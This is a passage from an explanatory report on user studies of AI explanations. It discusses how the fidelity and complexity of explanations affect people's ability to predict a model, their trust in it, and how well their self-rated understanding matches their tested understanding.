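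The uncertainty comes partly from large differences between people who saw the same explanations. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did little better than chance. When the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

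Average accuracy can hide this difference. A bank that tested an explanation on its customers might find good accuracy on average even if half of them learned nothing from it.

### Why so few people named the pattern

Only 14 of the 51 people shown fully correct explanations said that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. The coloured band showed them where to look, but they had to work out what mattered there. Many described something else, such as a general trend or the position of the band. Six of the 51 described only the band, not the curve beneath it.

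Some participants could use the pattern without describing it correctly. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 curves correctly, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. The other 11 may have learned to associate a shape with a class without being able to put it into words. Baer and colleagues also acknowledge that short written answers are hard to classify, and the two researchers who sorted them at first disagreed about 27 of the 200.

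Describing the pattern did not guarantee good predictions either. At 85% correctness, 17 people described it, but only 8 of them got at least 16 predictions right. The other 9 may have known that peaks and valleys mattered but looked for them in the wrong place because the band was slightly off.

The researchers could not explain why so many people stayed near chance with a perfect explanation. The task was abstract, participants had only 20 curves to learn from, and some curves may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule. Still, the result shows that perfect fidelity is not enough for understanding, even when the rule can be stated in one sentence.

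### Earlier studies of fidelity

Baer and colleagues review several earlier studies that found no clear link between fidelity scores and how well people performed. In one, Nguyen and colleagues (not the Nguyen who studied medieval copyists) tested explanations of image classifiers. The explanations' scores did not predict how well people and the AI performed together. People often succeeded with poor explanations, probably because they could recognise the image themselves.

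Colin and colleagues used forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, to test explanations that highlighted parts of images. They found no clear link between an explanation's fidelity score and how well people predicted the model. For some sets of images, people did worse with the explanations that scored higher. Kares and colleagues compared three methods of highlighting images and found that the best method depended on whether they judged by fidelity scores, tests of people's performance or people's own ratings.

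Fidelity may still matter despite these results. The researchers compared existing methods, which differ in appearance and complexity as well as in fidelity. A more faithful method might produce a more cluttered image, which could cancel any benefit from its fidelity. The differences in fidelity were also often small, and Baer and colleagues' comparison of 85% with 100% shows that the effects of small differences are hard to detect.

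Other researchers compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues found that wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found that wrong explanations of architectural styles made people perform worse both with an AI and later when working alone. Cabitza and colleagues reported a similar pattern for logic puzzles. All three studies measured how well people did the task, so the explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI without changing how well they understood it.

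Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the fidelity of explanations but kept their length constant. They showed people the decisions of a classifier for offensive posts, with four words highlighted in each post. The high-fidelity version highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's decision, and the low-fidelity version highlighted random words. For the most accurate classifier, the four most influential words alone were enough to reproduce 98% of its decisions, compared with 74% for the random words.

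The effect of highlights on trust depended on the classifier's accuracy. When it classified about 76% of posts correctly, random highlights reduced trust but faithful ones did not. When it classified about 97% correctly, both types reduced trust. The classifier's accuracy influenced trust more than the explanations did. Papenmeier and colleagues asked people how well they thought they understood the system but did not test their understanding, so we can't tell from the experiment whether faithful highlights improved it.

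### What forward simulation measures

Forward simulation has become a common test because it produces a score and does not rely on self-reports. But researchers have used it to measure different abilities. In the alien experiments, people predicted a recommendation by following rules they could see, so the test mainly measured how well they could read the rules. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the explanation did not reveal the answer, and people had to learn the rule from examples.

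In the comparison of rules and weights, accuracy with the tree for mushrooms fell from 78.7% to 63.9% when people had to remember the tree instead of seeing it on screen. A loan officer who always has the explanation at hand may only need to be able to use it while looking at it, but a doctor who must recognise a bad recommendation without time to consult an explanation needs to remember it.

Someone can also do well at forward simulation and still be unable to do the task that matters to them. The apartment experiments found that people could get better at predicting a model without getting better at catching its mistakes. In the wine task, people were much better at predicting the network than at changing its decision. For the woman whom the lender rejected, it would be much better to ask what would get her a loan than to test whether she can predict other applicants' results.

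Prediction is still a useful minimum test. If people can't predict a model's decisions in a simple task, even with an explanation, they probably haven't learned how the model makes them.

### Feeling of understanding and tested understanding

People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for any of these tests. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people who saw fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were 70% correct, 40% still agreed, and when they were 55% correct, 37% did, although both of these groups performed close to chance.

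Among people who saw fully correct explanations, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations from .28 to .43 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero, so people could not reliably tell when a faulty explanation had taught them nothing. A developer who relied on ratings would be least likely to notice a problem when the explanations were wrong.

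People can also give low clarity ratings to explanations that help them, so choosing explanations by those ratings alone can exclude useful ones. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided whether to approve eight loans, with different kinds of help from an AI. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable than other kinds, but made more accurate decisions with them.

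In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) varied how much detail people received about a model's training data. Participants preferred detailed explanations and felt that they understood more, although reading them took more mental effort. Letting people reveal the details gradually did not reduce the effort, but it made them feel that they had learned more. These findings are a reason not to assume that people always want short explanations, but they do not show that participants learned more from the longer ones.

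### Complexity and fidelity in the same experiment

The main experiments changed different things:

| Study | Complexity | Fidelity | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Varied | Varied, but mixed with complexity | Statements about the system, trust |
| Lage and colleagues | Varied | Perfect, because the rules were the system | Time, accuracy, ease of use |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Two or eight features | Perfect, because the formula was the model | Predicting the model, correcting its mistakes |
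| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Two levels | Fixed at 90% | Predicting the model, changing its decision |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Fixed at four words | High or low | Trust, perceived understanding |
| Baer and colleagues | Fixed size of band | Four levels | Predicting the model, naming the pattern |

None of these experiments varied complexity and fidelity independently, and it is not clear that anyone has. Suppose a lender can explain its model with three features and 80% fidelity, or with six features and 90%. The experiments on complexity suggest that the longer explanation will take more time to read. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that the higher fidelity might help, though they could not confirm a benefit for a difference of 15 points. These separate results cannot show whether the longer explanation would be better overall, because readers may ignore the three extra features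 that make it more faithful.

The apartment task would be a good starting point for such an experiment because its two models already use different numbers of features and give the same predictions. Researchers could show people either the real formula or an altered one that matches the model less often, with two or eight features in each case. They could then test whether people can predict the model's output, say what would change it and spot the model's mistakes. Comparing the four groups would show whether lower fidelity harms understanding more in a short explanation or a long one.

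Researchers would also need a comparison group that saw no explanation. Baer and colleagues did not have one, so they can't tell whether their 55% explanations simply didn't help or distracted people from something they might otherwise have noticed.

The participants and tasks also limit the conclusions. Most participants were online workers judging aliens, apartments, mushrooms or invented curves, and none were trying to understand a real decision about themselves, such as a refused loan. Someone with more at stake might read a long explanation more carefully, or be too worried to follow it.

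The kind of error may matter as much as the amount. Baer and colleagues moved the coloured band by the same distance on every curve a participant saw. The lender's 95% surrogate, by contrast, makes all its mistakes on one group, so someone who practised on other applicants would have no reason to suspect a problem until a member of that group applied.
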